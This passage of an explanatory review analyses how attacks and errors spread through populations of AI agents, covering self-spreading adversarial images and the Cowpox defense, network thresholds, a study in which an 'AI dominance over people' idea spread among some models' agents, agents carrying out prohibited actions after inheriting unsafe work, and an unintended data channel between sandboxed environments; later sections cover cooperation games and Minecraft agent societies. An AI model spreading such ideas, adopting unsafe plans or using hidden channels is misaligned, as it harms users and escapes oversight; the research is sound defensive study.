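The cure has side effects because it spreads the same way as the attack. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that agents tend to keep discussing the same one or two images, and that the defense cannot fully restore information lost in the process. When Ma and colleagues retested Cowpox on LLaVA-1.5, the variety of images that agents picked over 64 rounds fell to 41–60% of its normal level. An attacker can also obtain the cure and design a new image that outranks it. When Wu and colleagues tried this, it caused a second, smaller wave.

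#### Misses and false alarms in foresight-guided purification

In diagnostic tests with 800 agents, 70% of them infected, the private simulations identified 88–100% of carriers, depending on the image. If an agent finds and removes the image at that rate in every round, γ is far above one half and the criterion holds for any λ. In most runs with 128 agents, the defense removed every copy before the first conversation, so those runs show that it can detect the image but hardly test whether it can stop an infection already spreading.

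The calculation assumes that a carrier missed in one round is likely to be caught in the next. An image that consistently escaped detection would leave γ unchanged, even if the average detection rate were high. Ma and colleagues argue that such an image is hard to design because it can spread only by causing uniform behavior, which also makes it detectable. They did not test this argument in an experiment against an attacker who knows the defense.

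False alarms become a burden in large populations. The diagnosis wrongly flagged about 6–7% of clean agents. At that rate, a million clean agents would produce roughly 60,000 to 70,000 false alarms every round, many of which could cause an agent to lose harmless memories. Using eight characters instead of four raised detection above 99%, but it doubled the running time again and reduced false alarms only to 5.5%.

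### Other models and mixed populations

LLaVA-1.5 is old and small, with 7 billion parameters in most of these runs. Gu and colleagues also infected populations running on its 13-billion-parameter version and on InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023. Ma and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen2-VL-7B, released in 2024, starting with four carriers among 128 agents. Every agent had been infected at least once by round 24, and at the peak 91% were misbehaving at once. The Cowpox defense was much less effective on Qwen2-VL-7B, where 67% of agents were still misbehaving at round 24, than on LLaVA-1.5, where 7% were. Ma and colleagues also report an infection on InternVL2-8B, but its figures match those for InstructBLIP to the second decimal, both with Cowpox and without a defense, so an error in the table seems likely.

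These experiments show that the attack works on more than one model, but they do not measure λ for the much larger commercial models of 2026. Operators could measure it without a large population. With 200 separate conversations between a carrier and a clean agent, they could estimate a transmission probability of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. That estimate and the album size are enough to tell whether an infection would be above the threshold, at least for the image tested.

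Identical agents are easier to attack because an image that works on one works on all. Diversity helps only if it affects transmission. Gu and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 on half of the agents and InstructBLIP on the other half, and an image aimed at both models infected nearly all of them. An image that worked on only one model might still spread through the whole population if all agents used the same retrieval module, because retrieval determines what they pass on. When Wu and colleagues mixed two retrieval modules as well as two models, the infection was less successful.

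Half the population would remain susceptible even if agents with the other retrieval module never picked up the image. Each carrier would then produce half as many new carriers, two instead of four in the example with λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, which is still above the threshold. If there were five equally common modules and the image worked on only one, the number would fall to 0.8 and the infection would die out.

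All of these results also depend on random pairing, which constantly brings carriers into contact with clean agents. If agents kept the same contacts, a carrier would often meet agents it had already infected. The agents studied also passed on an exact copy of the image, whereas an instruction that spreads as text could change whenever an agent rephrased it.

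## How network structure changes the spread of messages and errors

When agents are paired at random, a carrier keeps meeting new agents, so an infection grows equally fast in a population of any size. Most working systems instead have fixed channels, such as passing each agent's output to the next agent in line or routing everything through a manager. The pattern of links can then determine whether a message stops after one step or reaches every agent, even for the same number of agents, N.

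Suppose every agent that has a message sends it along all its links in every round. If transmission never fails, the time the message takes to reach every agent depends only on the network.

| Network | Rounds, 100 agents | Rounds, 1,000,000 agents | Spectral radius ρ, 100 agents | ρ, 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, from the first agent | 99 | 999,999 | 0 | 0 |
| Square lattice with joined edges, four neighbors each | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
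| Star, from an outer agent | 2 | 2 | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| The same lattice plus one hub linked to everyone | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1,002 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 1 | 99 | 999,999 |

The spectral radius matters when transmission can fail and carriers can recover. It is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every link and a 0 elsewhere. Roughly, it counts the onward links of a typical carrier, giving more weight to well-connected agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use it to estimate whether an error will grow in a team of agents. Let s_i be the probability that agent i is a carrier, λ the transmission probability per link and γ the recovery probability. While carriers are rare,

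s_i(t + 1) ≈ (1 − γ)s_i(t) + λ Σ_j a_ij s_j(t),

where a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages. After a few rounds, the number of carriers changes by a factor of about 1 − γ + λρ per round, so the error grows if λρ > γ.

On the lattice, the estimated threshold for λ/γ is about 0.25 at any population size. The true threshold is higher because a carrier's neighbors are often carriers already. In a star, the threshold is 1/√(N − 1), which falls from 0.10 for 100 agents to 0.001 for a million.

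### Why hubs lower the threshold

Networks of accounts or websites are usually less regular than a star or a lattice, and often only the agents' degrees are known. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, studied this case. If links are otherwise random, an infection spreads when

λ/γ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared degrees. An agent with many links is more likely to catch the infection and also passes it on more often. Following a random link leads to an agent with ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average, which can be far more than ⟨k⟩.

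In many scale-free networks, ⟨k²⟩ keeps rising as the network grows, so the threshold approaches zero. If the number of agents with k links falls off as 1/k³, the threshold shrinks as 1/ln N, which makes it about a third as high for a million agents as for 100.

A single hub can have a larger effect. The 100 agents on the lattice have ⟨k⟩ = 4 and ⟨k²⟩ = 16, which gives a threshold of 0.25. Adding a hub linked to all of them raises each agent's degree to 5 and gives the hub a degree of 100. The degrees now sum to 600 and their squares to 100 × 25 + 100² = 12,500, so the threshold drops to 600/12,500 = 0.048. An infection with λ = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 has a ratio λ/γ of 0.1, so it would die out on the lattice but could spread once the hub is added.

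| Ordinary agents | Threshold without hub | With hub, from the degrees | With hub, from the spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.0010 |

The degree formula exaggerates the effect of a lone hub because it treats links as random. If they were, a sixth of the hub's links would lead to another hub, but this network has only one. The spectral radius is calculated from the actual links. The threshold falls as the population grows by either measure.

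Both calculations assume that a hub uses all its links in every round. This is true of a manager that writes to a shared channel, and in effect of an account whose posts a recommender shows to everyone, but not of an agent that talks to one partner at a time. If each carrier contacts one random neighbor per round, it creates λ new carriers regardless of how many links it has. In the random-link approximation, the threshold is then λ > γ for any mix of degrees.

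### Errors in teams of three to five agents

Xie and colleagues fitted λ and γ to teams of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 runs per network. The "error" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact word.

| Network | Fitted λ | Fitted γ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
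| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so the growth condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached nearly every agent. The condition describes growth over many rounds, and a message can reach the end of a short chain in only a few. Results from a short chain may also overstate the danger in a long one. If each agent had only one chance to pass the codeword on, with a success rate of 92%, the codeword would cross four links 72% of the time and 100 links about 0.02% of the time.

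The difference in λ between the chain and the complete graph matters more for large populations. In the complete graph, an agent that hears from four carriers adopts the codeword with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, which is close to the 92% for an agent in the chain that hears from one. Each message may therefore have less influence when an agent reads several. The evidence is thin, because each fit uses only a handful of data points and starts all agents at the same average infection rate instead of placing the codeword where it actually began.

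Any projection to a larger complete graph depends on how λ changes with team size. If λ stayed at 0.37 among 1,000 agents, one carrier would infect about 370 others in a single round. If each agent instead divided its attention among all the messages it read, so that λ fell in proportion to 1/(N − 1), a carrier would infect about 1.5 others per round at any N. Xie and colleagues did not test larger teams, so their results don't show which case is right.

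They tested false claims in even smaller teams, of three or four agents, built with six common software frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. It reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the two star-shaped teams, a claim that began with the manager infected every agent, while one that began with a worker had infection rates of 16% and 10%.

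Networks with the same shape can have different transmission probabilities, so a measurement from one star-shaped system may be a poor guide to another. In a separate set of attack runs on two star frameworks, the fitted transmission probability λ was 0.22 for one and 0.47 for the other, and the final infection rates were 42% and nearly 100%, respectively.

Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each claim against a record of confirmed ones before forwarding it. In a star of four agents, its fastest setting reduced λ from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of infected agents from 80% to 18%. But the fitted γ was zero, so the error was still above the threshold and would grow by about 12% per round. In a star of 1,001 agents, where ρ is about 32, the number of infected agents would at first more than triple each round at the same λ. A short run may underestimate γ, but low infection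 after a few rounds does not show that the filter would contain an error in a large star.

Removing the original source may also come too late. If a hub has already sent its message, cutting its links leaves all the neighbors it misled in place. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared defenses that treated only the attacking agents with defenses that also treated the agents they had misled. When defenses left the misled agents untreated, attacks through memory succeeded 11% more often by the third round, and attacks through tools 30% more often.

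### Ideas that agents write down and pass on

The codeword had to survive only five rounds of conversation. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that persist because agents write them into their own files and then pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the dominance of AI over people.

The first experiment used a team of six coding agents, one of which was given an idea at the start. When this agent could message all the others, the harmless ideas spread among agents running on most of the models. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

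In a second arrangement, also with six agents, the first carrier could reach only one teammate, which could reach the others. Adoption was much lower because the idea usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others. Part of the difference may come from the ideas, which the researchers had refined in the fully connected team.

A chain of pairwise meetings tested whether ideas could spread over longer distances. In each meeting, a carrier and a clean agent could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then erased both agents' conversations but kept their files. Newly infected agents became the next generation's carriers, and each met new clean agents. Most runs used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the longest runs on ideologies covered ten generations. The success rates below are for ideas meant to make agents carry out a specific action.

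| Carrier | Success per contact, p | Contacts needed for growth, 1/p |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1.6 |
| Later agent with the idea in the file that is part of every prompt (88% of cases) | 55% | 1.8 |
| Later agent with the idea in another file (12% of cases) | 17% | 5.9 |

Agents that stored the idea in an ordinary file often did not mention it to their next partner. The weighted average for later carriers is about 50%.

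Papadopoulos and colleagues infer that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the chance that a carrier passes on the idea at each meeting. If p is 50%, each carrier must meet more than two agents. With one contact per carrier, an idea would survive five generations only 3% of the time. With three contacts, the number of carriers would grow by half each generation on average, from one to about 58 after ten generations, though about one idea in four would still die out by chance.

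These figures are projections, since nobody tested how the ideas spread in a large population. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings per generation, each with a new agent that had not encountered the idea. The 1/p rule therefore assumes that contacts are independent and always with such agents. In a closed team, a carrier soon runs out of them. The rule also assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts. If a few agents have far more and use them all, the idea can spread even when the average agent has fewer than 1/p contacts.

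The most doubtful assumption is that the transmission probability p is constant, because it depended strongly on the setting. Agents with tasks to do spread the ideas less, often because the work distracted them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped transmission almost completely, so warning half the population would roughly double the number of contacts needed for growth.

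Papadopoulos and colleagues found the lowest success rate in the setting with the widest reach, a local imitation of a social network they built for agents, where one post could reach many readers. Ideas that spread only as text got no further than the first agent they infected, because unrelated posts diluted them and agents were more suspicious of what they read there. Combining the 50% success rate from private conversations with the audience of a public feed would therefore greatly overestimate the spread.

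Messages can also change as they spread. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into one about dependence on Linux machines. Altered messages sometimes spread as well as the originals, so a stable infection rate does not mean that the original goal has survived. Instructions to copy the text word for word reduced this drift.

### Mutation, contagion and recovery

In all these experiments, researchers start by infecting an agent. In a Tencent study, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain where the first carrier comes from. An agent can start an unsafe course of action without outside influence, which they call an accidental mutation. The agent's behavior changes within one session, while the model's weights stay the same.

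Contagion then requires another agent to receive the unsafe plan and adopt it. An agent recovers when it corrects itself or an operator isolates or resets it. A recovered agent can become infected again.

For a population of similar agents, Wu and colleagues combine these steps in the reproduction number

R₀ = dq,

where d is the number of times a carrier hands its work to another agent before it recovers, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the unsafe plan. If R₀ is below 1, each mutation affects 1/(1 − R₀) agents on average, including the first. That is two agents at R₀ = 0.5 and 20 at R₀ = 0.95. A larger population produces more mutations, but the affected share stays about the same. If R₀ is above 1, a single mutation can spread to a large share of the population.

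Rarer mutations lead to fewer outbreaks but don't change R₀. Lowering R₀ requires fewer handoffs, more resistant recipients or faster recovery. If a population has several kinds of agents, a matrix of transmission rates between the kinds replaces dq, and R₀ is the spectral radius of that matrix.

Wu and colleagues measured only a single handoff. Across 20 scenarios and four models, agents carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases after receiving another agent's unfinished unsafe work. If q, the chance that a handoff passes on the unsafe behavior, were 40%, each affected agent would need to make more than 2.5 handoffs on average for the behavior to keep spreading. At 95%, it would need to make just over one.

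However, the experiment counted harmful actions and did not test whether the recipient would pass the plan on. It also gives no recovery rate, because it counted agents that timed out or failed to act as harmless, along with those that corrected themselves. The low rate on normal tasks is also uncertain, since no failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. R₀ is therefore unknown, and Wu and colleagues say their explanation still needs to be tested over several handoffs. That test would have to check the simple formula's assumptions that q stays constant and that contacts are independent.

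They also found that agents can have links their operators never intended. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network. Disabling the receiver's network access closed the channel. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that the link exists but not that agents would find it. An operator who estimates risk from the intended network could miss these links. A server or folder that every run can read and write is especially important because it can act as a hub with N links.

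## Cooperation when partners rarely meet again

Cooperation usually takes more than a single contact between agents, because an agent that helps a stranger gains nothing unless its help affects how others treat it later. Researchers often study this with the donation game, in which each of two partners can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Both are better off if both give than if neither does, but each earns most by keeping its money while the other gives. If the two never meet again and nobody else finds out, each earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does.

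Several mechanisms can sustain cooperation. Under direct reciprocity, an agent gives to partners that gave to it before, which requires the same two agents to meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, strangers treat an agent according to its reputation, so they need to learn what it did in the past, for example through gossip. Punishment imposes a loss on a cheat, such as a fine or a refusal to give, and works only if those who can impose it know about the offense. In each case, information about a particular agent has to reach whoever deals with it next. In a well-mixed population, this becomes less likely as the number of agents grows.

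Among people, gossip can promote cooperation better than fines. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) found that letting people send notes about others to their future partners raised both cooperation and earnings. Letting them pay to fine others lowered earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation. However, most research on reputation and punishment has used fairly small groups, as *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* points out, so evidence on the effects of scale comes largely from simulations.

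### Random and fixed partners

In Wu and Xiao's random-pairing simulations, about half the agents always kept their money. The others played tit for tat, giving unless they remembered that the partner had kept its money last time. Giving cost an agent 1 and earned its partner 3, and each agent remembered its last 20 encounters. After every 50 rounds, agents revised their strategies according to what they had earned.

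A short calculation explains why cooperation collapsed between 20 and 40 agents. Let q be the chance that an agent remembers its current partner. A tit-for-tat agent earns 2 when it meets another one, and loses 1 − q on average when it meets a cheat. A cheat earns 3(1 − q) from a tit-for-tat agent and nothing from another cheat. With equal numbers of both, tit for tat earns more if

½ × 2 − ½(1 − q) > ½ × 3(1 − q), which gives q > ½.

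The chance that the current partner is among the last 20 is

q = 1 − (1 − 1/(N − 1))²⁰,

or 66% for 20 agents and 41% for 40. It drops below one half at about 30 agents. A population of 1,000 would need a memory of about 700 encounters, and would have to play long enough to fill it.

Cooperation returned when Wu and Xiao gave the agents fixed partners. In the ring simulations, each agent played with its two neighbors and copied whichever neighbor earned more, and about a tenth of the agents cooperated at every size up to 100,000. With the same benefit and cost, a cooperator between two other cooperators earns 4 and a cheat bordering the cluster earns 3, so clusters of three or more cooperators can survive. The test with fixed partners better isolates the effect of who meets whom, because the ring agents also differ from the randomly paired agents in needing no memory.

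Repeated interaction with the same neighbors can also support cooperation in a wider group. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had groups of about 39 people contribute to a common fund and then play a two-person game with their neighbors on a ring. People cooperated less with neighbors who had contributed little to the fund, and low contributors gave more after both neighbors had refused to cooperate with them. A comparable arrangement would give each AI agent a few permanent partners that can see how it treats everyone else.

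### How far gossip reaches

If partners rarely meet again, agents have to rely on what others tell them. In Wu and Xiao's gossip experiment, each victim of cheating warned four random agents, and warnings lasted ten rounds on average. These warnings informed 75% of decisions among 10 agents but only 1.3% among 1,000, while a public record informed about 93%.

Uninformed agents gave in 65% of encounters on average and informed agents in 13%, so each informed decision lowered the chance of giving by 52 percentage points. Gossip should therefore lower the overall rate of giving by 52 points multiplied by the share of decisions that are informed. That is 39 points for 10 agents, 0.7 for 1,000 and 48 with a public record, which matches the simulations. The agents never changed their own willingness to give, so the experiment measured whether the penalty reached cheats but not whether it made them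 behave better.

The size at which gossip fails depends on how many agents hear each warning, f, and on how many rounds it lasts, τ. Suppose an agent keeps its money in a share k of its encounters. Each time, its victim creates f warnings, so about kfτ warnings about this agent are in circulation at any moment. The other N − 1 agents hold them, which gives

q ≈ kfτ/(N − 1).

With k = 0.35, f = 4 and τ = 10, there are 14 warnings. Among 1,000 agents, the next partner holds one with a probability of 1.4%, close to the simulated figure. (Among ten agents, 14 warnings overlap, so the formula no longer applies.) If gossip counts as failing once q drops below some fixed level θ, the critical size is

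N_c ≈ 1 + kfτ/θ,

which grows in proportion to fτ. For θ = 20%, it is 71 agents. Warning twice as many agents or making warnings last twice as long would roughly double it.

Wu and Xiao tested this law twice. The first design limited each agent to 20 warnings and defined the critical size, N_c, as the population at which q fell to half its level in small populations. The law failed this test because N_c grew only as (fτ)^0.245, so doubling fτ raised it by less than 20%. The amended design removed the memory limit and measured N_c at fixed levels of q (20%, 30% and 40%). The exponent was then 1.00, with confidence intervals between 0.97 and 1.04. Warning six agents for ten rounds failed at the same population size as warning three agents for twenty rounds.

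Wu and Xiao suggest that the memory limit caused the first failure, because new warnings pushed out old ones. If an agent can hold M warnings and receives a new ones per round, a warning lasts about

τ_eff = 1/(1/τ + a/M)

rounds. With τ = 10, M = 20 and two new warnings per round, this is five rounds instead of ten. Displacement is probably not the whole explanation. Over the settings of the amended experiment, the formula alone would give an exponent of about 0.4 or more. The moving threshold may account for the rest, since gossip that reaches more agents starts from a higher level and so also has a higher halfway point. The successful test confirms the law for unlimited memory, whereas real agents have limited prompts and storage.

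The same reasoning shows when gossip deters cheating. An agent that keeps its money saves 1. If four agents hear about it for ten rounds, and each is 52 points less likely to give it 3, its expected loss is

10 × 4/(N − 1) × 0.52 × 3 ≈ 62/(N − 1).

This exceeds 1 only in populations of up to about 63 agents. If every partner reads a public record, the loss is about 16 at any population size.

### Disagreement and public records

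Gossip that reaches only some agents can also hurt those that punish. If an agent refuses to give to a known cheat, the cheat becomes a victim and can spread a warning of its own, which agents unaware of the first offense take at face value. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2018 result by Hilbe and colleagues that established reputation rules can become unstable once agents' observations diverge. In the simulations of Wu and Xiao, each refusal leads to about

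R₀ = fpτ/(N − 1)

further refusals, where p is the chance that an informed agent refuses. With f = 4, τ = 10 and p = 0.8, this number exceeds one in populations of up to 32 agents. A small test may therefore show a wave of mutual punishment that would die out in a larger population.

More gossip brings opinions closer together. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) describes a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents alternate between observing others and sharing opinions about them. Agents rely on their own judgment when there is no gossip and all agree when gossip is unlimited, as they would with a public record. According to Wu and Xiao, this work shows that the number of gossip rounds needed for stable cooperation grows in proportion to population size. Similarly, in the formula for q, fτ must grow with N to keep the same share of decisions informed.

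A public record avoids that growth only if agents can find the relevant entries. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents read the entire public history of gossip before each decision, which would not work in a large population. The paper proposes retrieving only the messages about the current partner. If k = 0.35, each offense adds one entry, and entries last ten rounds, a record for 1,000 agents would hold about 3,500 entries. Only three or four of them would concern any one partner, and that number would not grow with N.

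The record also has to be reasonably complete. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents reported violations voluntarily, and the paper warns that many could go unreported. It suggests requiring each agent to review another randomly chosen agent from time to time. If every agent does one review every K rounds, each agent is also reviewed once every K rounds on average, regardless of population size.

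### How agents read a reputation

These results assume that agents respond to a warning once they have it. Wu and Xiao tested this with language models by asking for one decision at a time in a donation game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 donated in every trial when it knew nothing about its partner, and in none after a single report that the partner had previously kept its money. The same report about someone else had no effect. Most of the other models also donated less after the report about their partner, but DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning ignored it.

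The researchers then varied how many participants had reported the partner and how many were supposedly in the study. The table shows how often the models gave after 25 reports, which represented 62.5%, 12.5% or 2.5% of the participants. Each cell covers 24 decisions.

| Model and form of the report | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count only | 75% | 71% | 79% |
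| Claude Sonnet 5, count and percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning, count only | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning, count and percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

The stated population size had no detectable effect in any of four models when they saw only counts. Both models in the table gave more often as the stated population grew when they also saw the percentage. The count-only reports used milder wording, so the trend within each row is more informative than the difference between rows. The samples are also too small to rule out a modest effect of population size with counts alone.

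Other models were less sensitive to percentages. In a separate test with three reports, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never gave to a partner reported by 37.5% of participants. When the figure was 0.3%, GPT-5.5 gave 17% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 4% of the time. DeepSeek with reasoning showed a larger increase, from giving 17% of the time to 88%.

A platform that displays complaints against an agent as a percentage of all agents could weaken punishment as it grows. A cheat that meets one partner per round collects about as many complaints in a large population as in a small one, so doubling the population roughly halves the percentage. The share of the cheat's past partners that complained would be a better measure because it does not depend on population size.

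Wu and Xiao also ran the whole process with language models making the decisions and ordinary code delivering the warnings. In complete donation games, the models had almost always given until the last round, which left nothing to punish, so the researchers added one agent scripted to cheat. The process led to ten refusals among 8 agents, some of them reactions to earlier refusals, but to none in 945 decisions among 64 agents.

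This result shows a steep decline but does not identify a critical population size. The cheat meets one partner per round, and that partner is about nine times less likely to have heard a warning among 64 agents than among 8. If both runs were equally long, ten refusals among 8 agents would correspond to about one among 64, and about a third of 64-agent runs would have none by chance.

### Larger groups

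In the experiments with random pairing and gossip, the population grew, but agents still met in pairs. Larger groups create a different problem, because an agent that stops contributing in response to one cheater also hurts everyone else in the group.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three group games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In a public goods game, each member keeps or contributes one unit, and the group splits double the total contributions equally. In a collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives up one unit. In a common pool game, members harvest a shared stock that recovers only if enough of them hold back. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 cooperative and 512 selfish strategies per game and translated them into code, so no model had to run during play. Each program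 received the number of other players that had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

The researchers first mixed cooperative and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the collective risk game, larger groups usually did worse when most of their strategies were selfish. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even an entirely cooperative group achieved only half the possible welfare. Group size mattered less for Claude's and GPT's cooperative strategies in that game.

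In the second experiment, 512 simulated users played in groups of either 4 or 64. After every four games, each user compared its earnings with those of another user chosen at random and sometimes switched to that user's model and attitude. It switched 50% of the time if they had earned the same amount, and only 73% of the time if the other user had earned more by the largest possible margin. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

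| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The population had 512 users in both cases, so the decline is due to the size of the interaction group. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some, by chance, consist entirely of cooperative users and do very well. If half the users are cooperative, this happens in 6% of groups of four but almost never in groups of 64.

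Incentives also differ between the two group sizes. In the public goods game, contributors get back 2/n of each unit they contribute in a group of n, which is 50% in a group of four and 3% in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, a contribution matters only if it brings the group exactly to the threshold. If the other members each contribute with a 50% chance, the chance that it does is 38% in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64. Defection is harder to notice in the larger group. One defection lowers the share of cooperators that another member sees by 33 points in a group of four and by less than 2 points in a group of 64.

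Whether larger groups cooperate more or less can depend on how the game's payoffs scale with group size. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* explains that larger groups should cooperate more if the return on each contribution stays fixed, because full cooperation then becomes more profitable. They should cooperate less if the total benefit per member stays fixed, as it does in the public goods game of Willis and colleagues.

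Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, kept the return fixed at 0.4 per token and varied population and group size separately. Their language-model agents could discuss how much to contribute, rate their group members and form new groups based on the ratings. In four of the five main conditions, the agents also stated what they thought others typically contributed and what was acceptable. With groups of four, stating these expectations raised contributions by 1.27 tokens out of ten in populations of 12 and 16, and by 1.32 in a population of 20.

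Changing the group size to three or six also did not significantly change the effects of discussion, ratings and stated expectations. In groups of eight, however, stating expectations raised contributions by 0.62 tokens less than in groups of four. These comparisons measure how well each mechanism worked, not whether larger groups contributed less overall.

The results don't rule out a collapse in larger populations, because these agents still met often. If groups of four are drawn at random for 20 rounds, two given agents share a group about 5.5 times on average in a population of 12, 3.2 times in a population of 20, and 0.06 times in a population of 1,000.

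The rating system would also take longer to exclude a cheat as the population grew. The software excludes an agent when its average rating from all the others falls from 1 to below 0.15. In each round, only the agent's three current group members can rate it, and each can lower the rating it gives by at most 0.8. Through ratings alone, exclusion takes at least 4 rounds among 12 agents, 7 among 20 and 354 among 1,000. Averaging only the ratings from agents that had met the cheat would remove this delay.

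## Jobs, rules and beliefs in game-world societies

Agents in the cooperation experiments had only a few possible moves. In a game world they can also travel, gather materials, make things and talk to anyone nearby, so they can develop jobs, laws and shared beliefs. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera, describes societies of 10 to just over 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Players dig up materials and combine them into items, many of which require other items first. Mining gold, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron.

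Most of the results come from groups of 25 to 50 agents, and Altera did not compare populations of different sizes in any of its experiments.

| Subject | Agents | Runs per condition | What Altera varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items | 25 | 5 | Agent design |
| Relationships | 50 | Not stated | Whether agents could track others' feelings and intentions |
| Jobs | 30 | 3 | The same ability, and the village's goal |
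| Taxes | 29 | 4 | Influencers' opinions, whether the law could change, agent design |
| Memes and religion | 500 | 1 | Nothing |

Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server, and some agents stopped responding at times. Altera therefore based its analysis of memes and religion on a single run with 500 agents. The results on jobs and taxes came from groups of 30 and 29, but the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues mentions them in the same sentence as up to 1,000 agents, which can mislead readers.

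### Agents that do several things at once

Each agent in *Project Sid* consists of ten modules that run at the same time but at different speeds. Small, fast networks handle reflexes, while slower modules use a language model to set goals or interpret other agents' behavior. All modules read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state.

Running modules in parallel can make an agent contradict itself. The agent might use its speech module to promise another agent a pickaxe while a different module sends it exploring. The other agent might then try to mine with a pickaxe it never received. To prevent this, Altera added a controller that reads a filtered summary of the agent's state, makes one high-level decision and passes it to the other modules.

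In the first test, Altera placed 25 agents too far apart to interact. Each found an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes. In a longer test under the same conditions, 49 agents together found about 320 items in four hours, roughly a third of the items in the game. A larger group finds more items even if everyone works alone, so this total is not evidence of teamwork.

Fifty agents that could interact formed lasting likes and dislikes. The average opinion of an agent matched its actual likeability more closely when more agents had formed an opinion of it. The correlation was 0.65 across agents with at least one observer and 0.91 across those with at least eleven. The slope stayed at 0.37, which suggests that averaging removed noise without making individual observers better judges. The 0.91 correlation comes from only 18 agents.

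Altera concludes that some patterns, such as introverts having fewer social ties, could not have appeared in smaller groups. It did not run smaller groups to check this, and the pattern might exist in a group of five but be impossible to measure.

### Specialization into jobs

In the job experiments of *Project Sid*, groups of 30 agents spent 20 minutes in one village. All the agents had the same personality, including a preference for working alone, and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent reconsidered its subgoal after reading what others were doing. GPT-4o later read these subgoals, five at a time, and named the role that fitted them best.

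The agents became farmers, miners, guards, blacksmiths and so on, and mostly kept these roles, although the prompt told them to keep a subgoal until they achieved it. Their actions also differed by role, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences. Some labels were debatable. For example, GPT-4o classified an agent that worked on automated farming as an engineer rather than a farmer.

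Altera then removed the social awareness module, which agents use to infer others' goals and intentions. Roles became more alike across the village and no longer lasted, probably because identical agents with the same goal tend to choose the same subgoal unless they notice others already working on it.

In other runs, the researchers changed the common goal but never removed it. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages that aimed to create a military society, and curators and collectors only in those that aimed for an artistic one. These comparisons show that both the goal and awareness of others affect specialization among 30 agents, but they don't show whether 300 agents would specialize further.

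### How many agents a rare job needs

A larger population could support more specialized jobs because it provides more customers. Adam Smith made this point about human economies in 1776, when he argued that the size of the market limits the division of labor. If a specialist can serve s requests per hour and each agent makes d requests per hour, a full-time job requires

N = s/d

agents. Suppose that a toolsmith can make 12 pickaxes an hour and each agent wears one out every five hours. Then d is 0.2, and one toolsmith needs 60 customers. In a village of 30, the toolsmith would be idle half the time and would probably do other work as well. A mapmaker who can draw ten maps an hour, for agents that each need a new one every 50 hours, would need 500 customers. They would also have to be within reach, so 500 agents scattered over several towns might support only a mapmaker who travels.

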